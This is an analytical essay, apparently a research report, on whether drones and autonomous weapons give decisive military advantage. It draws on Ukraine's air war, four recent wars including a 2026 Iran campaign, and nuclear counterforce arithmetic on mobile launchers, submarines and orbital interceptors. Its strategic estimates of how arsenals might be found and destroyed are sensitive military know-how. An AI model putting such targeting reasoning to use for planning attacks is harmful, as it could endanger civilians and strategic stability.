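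All these figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to appear successful to its citizens and in need of help to its allies. *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) warns that the 55 and 80 percent figures may rest on different periods and methods. Interception rates also vary a great deal from day to day. *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV) cites an air force report from 30 September, the last day of a month that averaged 55 percent. The weekly totals for propeller drones include unarmed decoys, which the October total leaves out. A drone that Ukraine fails to stop may still crash or miss its target.

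Civilian casualties, like the counts, suggest that the defence is not winning. Fenbert reports a United Nations finding that 95 percent more Ukrainian civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025. Ballistic missiles caused some of those deaths, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of drones alone.

Russia has the same problem. Its defence ministry said it shot down 1,017 Ukrainian drones over 20 regions in the night before 29 November. Culverwell (2026) reports in *Russia claims over 1,000 Ukrainian drones downed in one night* that fires were burning across industrial towns that morning. The ministry announces only the drones it shoots down, so nobody can calculate a Russian interception rate to compare with Ukraine's.

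### What attack and defence cost

Suppose Russia launches 100 propeller-driven Shaheds at $20,000 each, which is DroneXL's estimate of their cost. It spends $2 million. At the lower end of Drapatyi's range, Ukraine shoots down 95 of them. Assume that it uses only interceptor drones, that each costs $3,000, and that half of them hit. The price is in the range that Ukrainian makers were quoting in 2025, and the hit rate is a guess. Ukraine then needs 190 interceptors:

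cost of defence = 190 × $3,000 = $570,000

Ukraine spends less than a third as much as Russia. It would still spend slightly less than Russia if only 15 percent of its interceptors hit, so the result does not depend much on the guessed hit rate. Radars and crews cost extra, but they can serve for many nights. Only five of the 100 Shaheds get through, so Russia pays $400,000 for each one that arrives, and the Shahed is no longer cheap by that measure.

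Jets change this calculation. If Ukraine stops 80 percent of them, 20 out of 100 get through, four times as many as with propeller drones. A jet is then the better purchase for Russia if it costs less than $80,000, four times the price of a propeller drone. At the General Staff's rates for late November, 23 percent of jets and 9 percent of other drones get through, which lowers the limit to about $51,000. These limits ignore the greater damage that a fast drone can do when it hits.

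The cost of defence changes even more. Drapatyi says that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jets. If he means 40 percent of those that Ukraine destroys, that is 32 out of 80. If each took one air-to-air missile costing $450,000, roughly the price of a new Sidewinder, the missiles alone would cost $14.4 million. That is more than the cost of the entire attack, unless each jet costs over $144,000. Using one $30,000 guided rocket per jet instead would cost under $1 million. Whether Ukraine can afford to shoot down the jets therefore depends largely on which weapon the F-16s carry.

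Shortages of missiles and working aircraft may limit Ukraine more than money does. Drapatyi told reporters that Ukraine was short of air-to-air missiles for its F-16s and Soviet-designed MiGs, and President Zelensky has said that repairs keep the F-16s on the ground too much of the time. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that Russia's jet-powered drones mainly threaten the cheap layer of defence that makes the rest affordable. Ukraine needs a cheap interceptor fast enough to catch them. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine, the manufacturer Wild Hornets had completed only the first stage of combat tests on such an interceptor by 4 December, six months after the jet-powered drones began arriving in large numbers.

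UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Racing to Make Geran-5 Too Fast for Ukraine's Drone Interceptors* reports that Russia is already redesigning its newest jet drone to exceed 600–700 kilometres an hour by moving the engine inside the body. A faster drone needs a better engine and more fuel, which will probably raise its price. If Russia has to keep paying for speed, its drones will become more like cruise missiles, and it will be able to afford fewer of them.

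### Why no lead became a breakthrough

To break through, an army has to gather troops, get them across open ground, and send more through the gap they open before the enemy can close it. Drones make each of these steps dangerous. Davis calls the area where both sides can find and strike each other a zone of contestation. Attackers have to cross it scattered, come together quickly to take a position, and scatter again before drones find them. Zagorodnyuk writes that Russia has largely given up large formations and sends forward groups of a handful of soldiers. Such groups are too weak to exploit a gap in the line.

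A defender can inflict these losses with few people. By Zagorodnyuk's figures, drone units make up about 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. This helps explain how Ukraine has held a long front with too little infantry. However, a lead in drones does not easily become an advance, because drones cannot occupy the ground they clear.

A lead in one kind of drone also does not remove the threat from other kinds. Zagorodnyuk describes the air over Ukraine as several layers, each with its own aircraft, sensors and defences. An army that stops every long-range drone can still lose vehicles to FPV drones flying just above the trees, and jamming every radio-controlled drone does not stop those controlled through cables. An attacker would have to suppress most kinds of drone at once for the days or weeks that a large advance takes.

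Ukraine came closest to doing this in August 2024, when it invaded Russia's Kursk region. Its jammers disrupted Russian drones and radios along a stretch of the border, and its troops took about 1,000 square kilometres within weeks. The jamming helped them break through, though surprise and weak defences probably mattered as much. Russia then used cable-guided drones, which the jammers could not affect, to attack the main road supplying Ukraine's troops. These drones helped Russia largely reverse Ukraine's gains by March 2025, when it retook the town of Sudzha.

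Some evidence suggests attacks could become easier again. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the attack destroyed the Russian positions. CSIS notes that people controlled all of them remotely. The operation was small, but it removed the attackers' greatest weakness, which is that soldiers have to cross open ground.

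Drones that strike 30 to 300 kilometres behind the line may become more important. They can hit depots, headquarters, air defences and reserves, a task that once required aircraft or expensive missiles. An army that cannot bring up its reserves will find it harder to close a gap in its line. But Ukraine's recent improvement at the front, which RUSI attributes only partly to drones, has not led to a breakthrough.

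The attacker has done better in the air war. Russia's jets got through in large numbers for months, and drones can attack a power station without infantry to follow them. But the campaign has not made Ukraine accept Russia's terms, and Ukraine has continued to strike Russian industry in return.

### What piloted drones can tell us about autonomous ones

Most drones at the front still have a pilot, so the war has not directly tested full autonomy, but it has tested several of the benefits autonomy is supposed to provide.

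Autonomy would make drones immune to jamming, but drones controlled through cables already are. The spread of cable drones made supply roads deadlier and helped Russia to recover Sudzha, but it did not break the stalemate. Each army soon had the same drones, and soldiers relied more on nets, guns and concealment. This suggests that jamming was not the only obstacle to a decisive advantage. An autonomous drone would have a longer reach than one on a cable, but it would still face the same nets and guns.

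Most Shahed drones fly to preset coordinates, so Russia can launch them in large numbers with little need for pilots. Ukraine has still largely contained the propeller models with interceptors, which work whether a person or software is steering the target. Russia regained its advantage with faster, higher-flying drones, which did not require better AI.

Countermeasures have also pushed Russia towards autonomy. Some of its long-range drones carried Starlink satellite terminals, which let a pilot steer them far behind the front, until Ukraine restricted the terminals' use in February 2026. By December jamming had forced some of the drones attacking Kyiv to rely on their own targeting software. The jamming still helped, because drones without a link to a pilot struck less predictably and probably less well.

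A state that depends on a foreign company can lose a communications link without any jamming. According to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026), restrictions on American satellite services showed how much Ukraine's defences relied on them. Autonomous weapons would reduce this dependence, so both armies have a reason to keep developing them even if neither gains a lead.

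The war provides much less evidence about an attack at the front by thousands of drones that choose their own targets. An FPV pilot flies one drone at a time, so soldiers usually face a few at once and can sometimes shoot them down or hide until they leave. Software could send hundreds against the same stretch of trench within a minute. Under the salvo model, a defence that copes with the present rate could then collapse. Neither the cables nor the Shaheds provide evidence on whether it would, because the Shaheds arrive in large numbers but mostly at fixed targets, and the FPV drones that can hunt moving soldiers attack only as fast as pilots can fly them.

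Autonomy could also change how quickly each side adapts. CSIS found that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. CSIS's interviewees included companies that make this software, and Russia has developed its own anyway. But a developer can send a software update to every new drone in a day, while a defender who has to build a faster interceptor may need half a year or more, as Ukraine has found with the jets. If most future improvements are in software and most countermeasures are in hardware, defenders could take longer to catch up than they have so far in this war.

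The two armies have also been unusually well matched, so we can learn little from their stalemate about an attack on an army that has no autonomous weapons and no time to build them.

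## Whether superior weapons have won wars outright

Four other wars give a better idea of what a one-sided advantage in weapons can achieve. Israel fought Syria in Lebanon in 1982, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Ethiopia used armed drones against Tigrayan forces in 2021, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In each, one side could find and destroy the other's forces far more easily than the other could strike back.

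Destroying an opponent's forces is only part of winning a war. The opponent must also accept the winner's terms or lose power to someone who will. Stam discusses Iran in these terms in *The firefight is won, but the war is lost*. Judged by satellite pictures, the United States won overwhelmingly, but Stam thinks it may have suffered a "catastrophic political defeat". A decisive advantage, as defined here, requires political victory.

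The four wars are direct evidence about superior weapons but only indirect evidence about narrow autonomous ones. None of the forces was fully autonomous. People flew the drones and chose almost all the targets. The main exceptions were weapons that can home in on a radar by themselves, such as Israel's anti-radiation missiles and Azerbaijan's Harop drones. American targeting in Iran also used a general-purpose language model, which is not a narrow system.

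### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

In the 1973 war, Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, most of them to ground-based missiles and guns. When Syria moved anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1981, Israel had a year to prepare. Its small reconnaissance drones watched the launchers for months, and Syrian crews left many of the mobile launchers in place.

On 9 June 1982 Israel sent decoys towards the valley. The Syrians switched on their radars and fired, which gave away their positions and used up missiles. Israel then jammed the radars, attacked them with anti-radiation missiles and bombed the launchers from crewed jets. It destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that afternoon. Over the following days, by its own count, it also shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft and lost none of its own in air combat, though ground fire brought down a few.

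Syria accepted a ceasefire two days after the attack, but fighting soon broke out again. Control of the air did not settle the fighting on the ground either. On the night of 10 June, Syrian troops trapped an Israeli tank battalion near the village of Sultan Yacoub, and it had to fight its way out the next morning.

Israel forced the Palestine Liberation Organization to leave Beirut by early September 1982. It also wanted a friendly Lebanese government that would make peace, but failed to get one. A bomb killed Lebanon's president-elect, an ally of Israel, that month. Lebanon signed an agreement with Israel in May 1983 and cancelled it less than a year later. Syrian troops stayed in Lebanon until 2005, five years after Israel's troops left.

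The Soviet Union quickly closed the gap in Syria's air defences by sending new missiles, and in December 1983 Syrian gunners and missile crews shot down two American jets over Lebanon. Israel's superiority in air combat lasted for decades, probably because it rested on training and organisation. Drones had made Israel's success on the first afternoon possible by finding the launchers and drawing their fire, but crewed aircraft did most of the destruction.

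### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan used a similar trick in 2020. It converted old An-2 biplanes to fly without pilots and sent them over Armenian positions. When air defences fired at the biplanes, Turkish-made TB2 drones and Israeli-made loitering munitions attacked the defences. The Armenian side relied mostly on Soviet-era systems that had trouble detecting small, slow aircraft. Armenia had bought modern Su-30 fighters but no missiles for them.

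Counts based on photographs and videos put Armenian losses at about 250 tanks and Azerbaijani losses at about 60. Azerbaijani troops captured roughly 100 of those 250, which drones cannot do. The death tolls were much closer, at about 3,800 soldiers on the Armenian side and 2,900 on the Azerbaijani side. Azerbaijan controlled the air but still lost about three soldiers for every four it killed, and most of its dead were killed taking ground.

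After 44 days of fighting, Armenia accepted a ceasefire that gave Azerbaijan part of Nagorno-Karabakh and all seven surrounding districts. Lightly armed infantry won the decisive battle by capturing the hilltop town of Shusha, which they approached through forests and ravines in weather that limited the use of drones.

Azerbaijan had several advantages that had nothing to do with drones. Its population and military budget were each more than three times Armenia's. Its troops made their fastest progress across the flat land in the south and gained much less in the northern mountains. Turkey supported it openly, while Russia, Armenia's ally, held that its treaty obligations did not cover Nagorno-Karabakh.

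This result has lasted. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in about a day, and the Russian peacekeepers did not intervene. More than 100,000 ethnic Armenians, almost the entire population, fled. Of the four wars, this is the clearest case of a state with better drones imposing its terms, although its opponent was small and fought largely alone.

### Ethiopia and Tigray, 2021

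Ethiopia's government went to war with the rulers of its northern region of Tigray in November 2020. It captured the regional capital within a month and lost it seven months later to Tigrayan fighters who had retreated to the countryside. By November 2021 those fighters had advanced to within about 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa, the national capital.

The government had meanwhile acquired armed drones from Turkey, China and Iran. The Tigrayans had few means of shooting them down, and their supplies had to travel hundreds of kilometres along exposed roads. One of their commanders, Tsadkan Gebretensae, said up to ten drones had been overhead at once. The Tigrayans announced their withdrawal on 20 December.

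It is hard to say how much of this the drones achieved. The government had also recruited huge numbers of new soldiers and militiamen, and the Tigrayans had failed to cut the road to Djibouti, which carries most of Ethiopia's imports. The Tigrayans' long supply lines would have been a problem even without drones. But a large army that depends on a few roads is an unusually good target, and the Tigrayans retreated within weeks of the heaviest strikes.

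Nobody has reliable figures for the military losses on either side. Estimates of all deaths in the war, including those from hunger and disease, go as high as 600,000. Drones also killed civilians, including more than 50 at a camp for displaced people in January 2022.

The drones saved the government but did not defeat Tigray's forces, which held most of the region for another ten months. Tigray's forces signed a peace agreement in November 2022, after a new offensive by Ethiopian infantry and the army of neighbouring Eritrea and a long blockade that cut off food, fuel and medicine. The agreement ended the main war, but Tigray's disarmament remained incomplete and armed groups from the neighbouring Amhara region kept control of western Tigray. In 2023 the government faced a new insurgency in Amhara, where it also used drones, and the insurgents were still fighting two years later.

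### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The American and Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. The United States alone struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's breakdown, which includes over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. According to *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (Shafaq News, 2026), about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that American forces attacked them as they appeared.

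The Maven system helped to choose targets by combining satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on a single map. It suggested which unit should attack a target, with what weapon and from which direction. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes. Klare writes that Anthropic's Claude, which joined the system in late 2024, let commanders sort possible targets by type and rank them by importance. Defense One (2026) cautions against exaggerating Claude's role, since it was one part of a much larger system. Human officers were supposed to review every target.

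CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping to strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The figures that Steckler cites for targets processed are higher still, at 5,000 a day with Claude. But processing a target is much quicker than hitting it:

targets struck per day = 13,000 / 38 = about 340

That is 7 percent of what the system could reportedly process. The pace also slowed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) puts the total after 13 days at about 6,000, or 460 a day, which leaves about 280 a day for the remaining 25. Software evidently did not limit the campaign. American forces flew around 10,000 air missions in the 38 days, about 260 a day, so the number of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets probably mattered more.

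Narrow software might have been enough to process targets as fast as they were struck. Computer vision alone could reportedly process 1,000 targets a day, three times the average number struck daily. Claude may still have improved the choice of targets or saved staff time, which these figures don't measure.

Faster processing also did not correct bad information. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps had never recorded the change. Klare notes that it is unclear whether AI played a part, and officials blamed human error. A system that relies on such maps can quickly pass their mistakes on to commanders.

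### What the bombing missed

Thirteen American service members had died by 8 April, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026). Estimates of Iranian deaths over the whole war range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600. By the American military's count, around 80 percent of Iran's air defences were destroyed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists over 155 vessels damaged or destroyed.

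Iran's missiles survived much better. In Open to Debate's *Who Is Winning the Iran War*, recorded on 7 July 2026, Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council and Suzanne Maloney of the Brookings Institution disagreed about almost everything, but both accepted that Iran had lost only about a third of its missile stockpile. American forces had by then hit 450 missile storage sites. Missiles can be hidden in tunnels and drones in sheds, whereas air-defence radars reveal their position when they transmit, and warships are hard to hide in a gulf. American pilots had the same trouble finding Iraq's mobile Scuds in 1991, and 35 years of better sensors had not solved it.

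Iran also did not need to win in the air. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces its strategy to a "mosaic defense" that the Revolutionary Guard adopted in 2005. Local commanders would keep fighting on their own if an attack killed the leadership, as happened in this war. Iranian forces fired thousands of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, attacked Israel and American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's outlet to the ocean, to most shipping. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) calls the aim strategic attrition, meaning that Iran tried to inflict growing losses on its opponents until they gave up.

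A small remnant of a drone force can be enough to deter shipping. Suppose Iran began with 10,000 attack drones and bombing destroyed 95 percent of them. The remaining 500 would allow ten launches a week against ships for almost a year. If escorts shot down nine out of ten, one would still hit a ship each week, and many shipowners would refuse to sail. Protecting every tanker therefore requires stopping a far larger share of the drones than defeating an army does. Zagorodnyuk treats both Iran and Ukraine as evidence that controlling the sky where jets fly does not remove the drones below.

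The fighting paused on 8 April. The United States blockaded Iran's ports five days later, after talks failed. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but it collapsed on 8 July, and the American blockade resumed the following week. By late August, The Straits Times' *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (2026) was describing a costly stalemate. Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026) reported on 10 November that Donald Trump considered the war "militarily, effectively over", while traffic through the strait was still about 65 percent below its pre-war level. Talks were still frozen a week later, according to Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026).

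### Who thinks the United States won

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success, and compares the count of targets to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, from which American leaders could learn little about who was winning. Long War Journal's *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) had taken a milder view in April, finding that Iran's core forces were degraded but some of the stated objectives were not fully achieved. The Stimson Center judges that the war achieved far less than the Trump administration promised.

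Kroenig disagrees. He argues that the United States accepted higher energy prices, which will eventually fall, in exchange for the "decimation" of a dangerous enemy. He cites American military figures that 85 to 90 percent of the industry behind Iran's missiles, drones and navy was damaged or destroyed, and an Iranian estimate of $270 billion in wartime damage. He expects closing the strait to give Iran less leverage over time, because Gulf states will build routes around it. Jeffrey (2026), in *Iran Didn't Win the War*, considers a longer period, starting with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, and finds Iran much weaker at the end of it.

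Maloney replies that Iran threatened its neighbours mainly through allied militias, missiles and drones, which survived, and hardly at all through its small air force. She thinks the assassination of Khamenei helped the regime by settling a difficult succession in favour of his son Mojtaba. She attributes the real damage to the nuclear programme to the Twelve-Day War of June 2025. Drezner (2026), in *Did the U.S. Actually Win the Iran War?*, agrees about the programme and adds that destroying it each time Iran rebuilds it would commit future presidents to unpopular attacks.

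Much of this dispute is over how to define success. Iran can be far weaker than before and still refuse American terms. Neither optimist claims that the United States could dictate terms. Kroenig has written that the United States won "on points" without a knockout, and Jeffrey calls a final victory "unattainable". Both made their case before the June agreement collapsed. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in April that it was too soon to tell whether the war had been worth it. A blockade could still force concessions that the bombing did not, though it had not done so by late 2026.

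A better objection to using Iran as evidence against superior weapons is that poor planning may have wasted them. Shuker and Milburn cite two officials who believed that warships in the right place from the start could probably have kept the strait open. But an open strait would have reduced Iran's leverage without making it give up its missiles or its uranium enrichment.

The war also didn't test massed autonomous weapons. The attackers relied on crewed bombers and fighters, with LUCAS drones in a supporting role. Charles Ferguson's argument that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day would have won the war therefore remains partly untested. Such a force could have struck many more than 340 targets a day, but it would still have had to find the missiles in the tunnels. The American force had general AI as well as narrow software and still failed to impose terms, so it would probably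 not have done better with narrow software alone.

### What the losers lacked

| Opponent | What it lacked | Who took or held the ground | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 1982 | Mobile, well-hidden air defences | Israeli ground forces, for a time | Limited; the agreement with Lebanon lasted less than a year |
| Armenian forces, 2020 | Modern air defence, numbers and an ally willing to fight | Azerbaijani infantry | Lasting |
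| Tigrayan forces, 2021 | Air defence and safe supply lines | Ethiopian troops and militias, later with Eritrea's army | Retreat in 2021; peace terms only in 2022 |
| Iran, 2026 | Air defence and a navy able to survive | Nobody; there was no invasion | None by late 2026 |

All four opponents had air defences that failed or hardly existed, so this weakness alone cannot explain why only some of them accepted terms. The Armenian forces had to defend fixed positions in a small territory and could not replace what they lost. Iran is more than ten times the size of Azerbaijan and Armenia combined, had spent two decades preparing for the loss of its air defences, and could hurt the world economy from a coastline it still controlled.

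Drones therefore seem most likely to help decide a war against a small state or an army in the open that has no strong ally and cannot strike back at anything its enemy values. Better software would widen this group of opponents somewhat, because it could find more of the vehicles that Armenian or Tigrayan crews hid. An opponent like Iran would still not belong to the group unless the attacker could find nearly all of its hidden weapons or was willing to invade.

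The size of the demand also matters. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, lost no soldiers in combat, and got what it wanted without a ground invasion. But it only asked Serbia to leave one province, Kosovo, where most people wanted the Serbian army gone. Russia had also stopped backing Serbia's refusal, and NATO had begun to discuss sending troops. A government can withdraw from one province and stay in power. Iran's leaders had heard Trump announce the end of their regime, so they had much less reason to give in.

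### After the shooting

A state that wants to rule the territory it has won needs people to police towns, collect taxes, settle disputes and work out which residents will cooperate. Drones can watch a road and kill those who use it, but human officials and local allies still do the rest. Ethiopian soldiers held Tigray's capital for seven months, before Ethiopia had most of its armed drones, and could not control the countryside around it. In 2003, American troops with the best precision weapons in the world overthrew Iraq's government in about three weeks, then fought insurgents for more than eight years.

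Azerbaijan largely avoided the problem of governing a large population that rejected its rule. Most of the land it regained in 2020 had been nearly empty since its Azerbaijani inhabitants fled in the 1990s, and the Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh left within days of Azerbaijan's attack in 2023. A country that conquered Taiwan or Iran could not expect the population to leave.

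## Whether autonomous weapons could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

None of the four losers in those wars had nuclear weapons. A rival that has them can refuse intolerable terms even after losing every conventional battle, unless the attacker first carries out a counterforce strike that leaves the rival with almost nothing to fire back.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times richer than North Korea, but Washington still cannot dictate terms to Russia or North Korea on matters they consider vital.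 Russia and North Korea both have some ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability.

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write that a state can protect its nuclear forces by putting missiles in reinforced silos, hiding them, or building a great many. More accurate warheads have made silos less effective. A warhead launched from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Autonomy adds little against silos, which don't move and whose positions are usually known, so autonomous weapons would matter mainly against hidden forces.

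### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks that can disperse in a crisis and drive between hiding places. Finding these trucks partly involves sorting images, which narrow software does well. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more data on them than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, and photographs of them can be used to train the software. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that drones could keep launchers under constant watch.

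Thomas MacDonald modelled a satellite version of this search in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT. He found that an attacker with 50 or more radar satellites could track mobile launchers, and that the system would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. But he found that cheap countermeasures would defeat it. Lalwani's examples include decoy trucks and netting over roads.

A launcher can also move after the attacker finds it. The area where it might be grows with the square of the delay:

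area to attack = π × (speed × time)²

A truck carrying a missile launcher at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After three minutes, the area is about 13 square kilometres. Roads and rivers make both figures smaller in practice. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a RAND model with the same logic, in which an attacker whose warheads took ten minutes to arrive would need three of 475 kilotons, or five of 100 kilotons, to be sure of covering one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work.

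An autonomous drone circling above a mobile launcher could cut the delay between finding the launcher and striking it to seconds, which better satellites could not do. A small warhead can wreck a missile on a truck. Getting the drones there would be difficult, however. At 180 kilometres an hour, a propeller drone takes 11 hours to fly 2,000 kilometres, and the rival could use that time to shoot down the drone, scatter its launchers or fire its missiles.

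In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and launched them near several airfields, which spared them a long flight. They hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. This is the closest so far to a drone attack on a nuclear arsenal, but the bombers stood in the open at known bases, and the raid left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched. A similar raid on mobile missile launchers would have the best chance in peacetime, when many are in their garrisons. Once a crisis had begun, the attacker would have to search for launchers dispersed in forests.

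The 2026 war with Iran shows how much of a dispersed launcher force a strong air force can destroy. Less than two weeks into the war, the Israeli military estimated that it and the United States had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's ballistic missile launchers (Vilches Arguello, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, 2026). A week of intensive strikes had barely changed that number (The Express Tribune, *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes*, 2026). By early April, American intelligence thought that half the launchers were still intact, including some that bombing may have buried (Ynet, *US intelligence*). The Soufan Center (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of destroying launchers to crews that fired and then quickly drove away.

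Iran's launchers are harder to eliminate in one respect, because many are ordinary trucks that it can replace cheaply (Atashjameh 2025, *Ballistic Missile Launchers*). The attackers also did not use nuclear weapons to blanket whole areas. On the other hand, they had five weeks and faced few working air defences, yet still eliminated only somewhere between half and two-thirds of the launchers. An attack on Russia or China would have to succeed within minutes or hours against much better air defences.

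### Submarines

Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and most other signals. Searchers rely mainly on sound, but the sea distorts it and noise from ships, waves and animals drowns it out. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe how AI might help find submarines by combining faint clues from sonar, from devices that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Autonomous underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at a Washington think tank, goes further in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He proposes large constellations of satellites carrying radar and lasers, and writes that some lasers can detect submarines down to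 200 metres. But lasers need clear weather, radar picks up wakes only in certain conditions, and both lose the submarine between sightings. Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could keep track of it.

The number of drones is a problem in itself. Suppose each can detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, which is probably generous for a small, battery-powered machine, and the submarine may be anywhere in 26 million square kilometres of ocean (10 million square miles):

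drones needed = 26,000,000 / (π × 10²) = about 83,000

The drones would also need to recharge and to report what they heard. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and a drone that surfaces or transmits loudly reveals its position. Horowitz judges that limits on size, power and communication will make real-time tracking difficult, and that better AI alone will not remove those limits. Any submarine the drones miss could carry up to 200 warheads.

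A submarine is much easier to find if it must pass through a narrow channel. Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and Lieber and Press write that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol. Britain usually has only one such submarine at sea, so an attacker that followed it out of port would have found Britain's entire deployed arsenal. The American fleet, spread over two oceans, is a far harder target. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

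### Interceptors in orbit

An attacker that fails to destroy all of its rival's missiles before launch could try to shoot down the rest in flight. A long-range missile is easiest to find in its first few minutes of flight, while its engines burn brightly and before it releases its warheads and decoys. The American Golden Dome programme therefore includes plans for satellites that would ram missiles during this phase.

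The trouble is that satellites keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many a defence would need. Suppose a North Korean missile burns for 100 seconds, the system takes 30 seconds to detect it and release an interceptor, and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second. It has 70 seconds to reach the missile, so it must start within 280 kilometres. The satellites spread over about 347 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface:

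satellites per missile = 347,000,000 / (π × 280²) = about 1,400

Stopping four missiles launched together from one base would thus take more than 5,000 satellites, with one shot at each missile. North Korea may not have a missile that burns that fast, and slower-burning ones are easier to intercept. But China has 110 silos in its Hami field alone. Even if the missiles there burn for 190 seconds, stopping them would take 25,000 to 30,000 satellites by the same method.

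Autonomy helps most by shortening the delay before interceptors are released. If software could release them after 15 seconds instead of 45, each would have time to fly 340 kilometres instead of 220, and the defence would need less than half as many. But nobody would have time to check the decision. Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch, and that a rival could fire cheap unarmed rockets to make it waste interceptors.

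A rich state could conceivably launch this many satellites, since the Starlink network already has more than 10,000. But it would have to replace about a fifth of them every year, and the rival could attack them. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from an American weapons laboratory, which estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptors at a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. The rival could also clear a path by attacking only the satellites overhead when it launches.

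### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose the rival has 50 launchers and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others:

average number of survivors = 50 × 0.05 = 2.5

chance that none survives = 0.95⁵⁰ = about 8%

At 99 percent per launcher, the chance that none survives rises to about 61 percent, which still means a nuclear reply in two attempts out of five. To have a 90 percent chance of complete success, the attacker would have to destroy each launcher with a probability of about 99.8 percent. Every launcher that the rival adds makes this harder:

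| Launchers | None survives, at 95% each | None survives, at 99% each | None survives, at 99.8% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 82% |
| 200 | Almost 0% | 13% | 67% |

Missile defence can make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose the attacker destroys 95 percent of the launchers, each surviving launcher fires one missile, and the defence intercepts 80 percent of those missiles. On average, only 1 percent of the original force gets through, and the chance that nothing gets through is the same 61 percent as before. A defence that is hopeless against a full arsenal could therefore be useful against what remains after a first strike, which is one reason Russia and China object to missile defence.

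These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but drones running the same software tend to fail together. Suppose a new kind of netting has a 5 percent chance of fooling all the attacker's drones and otherwise fools none. The average number of surviving launchers is still 2.5, but the chance that none survives rises from 8 percent to 95 percent. In the other 5 percent of cases, all 50 survive. The true odds would lie somewhere between these extremes, and the attacker could not find out where by rehearsing, because testing its drones on the rival's actual launchers would start the war.

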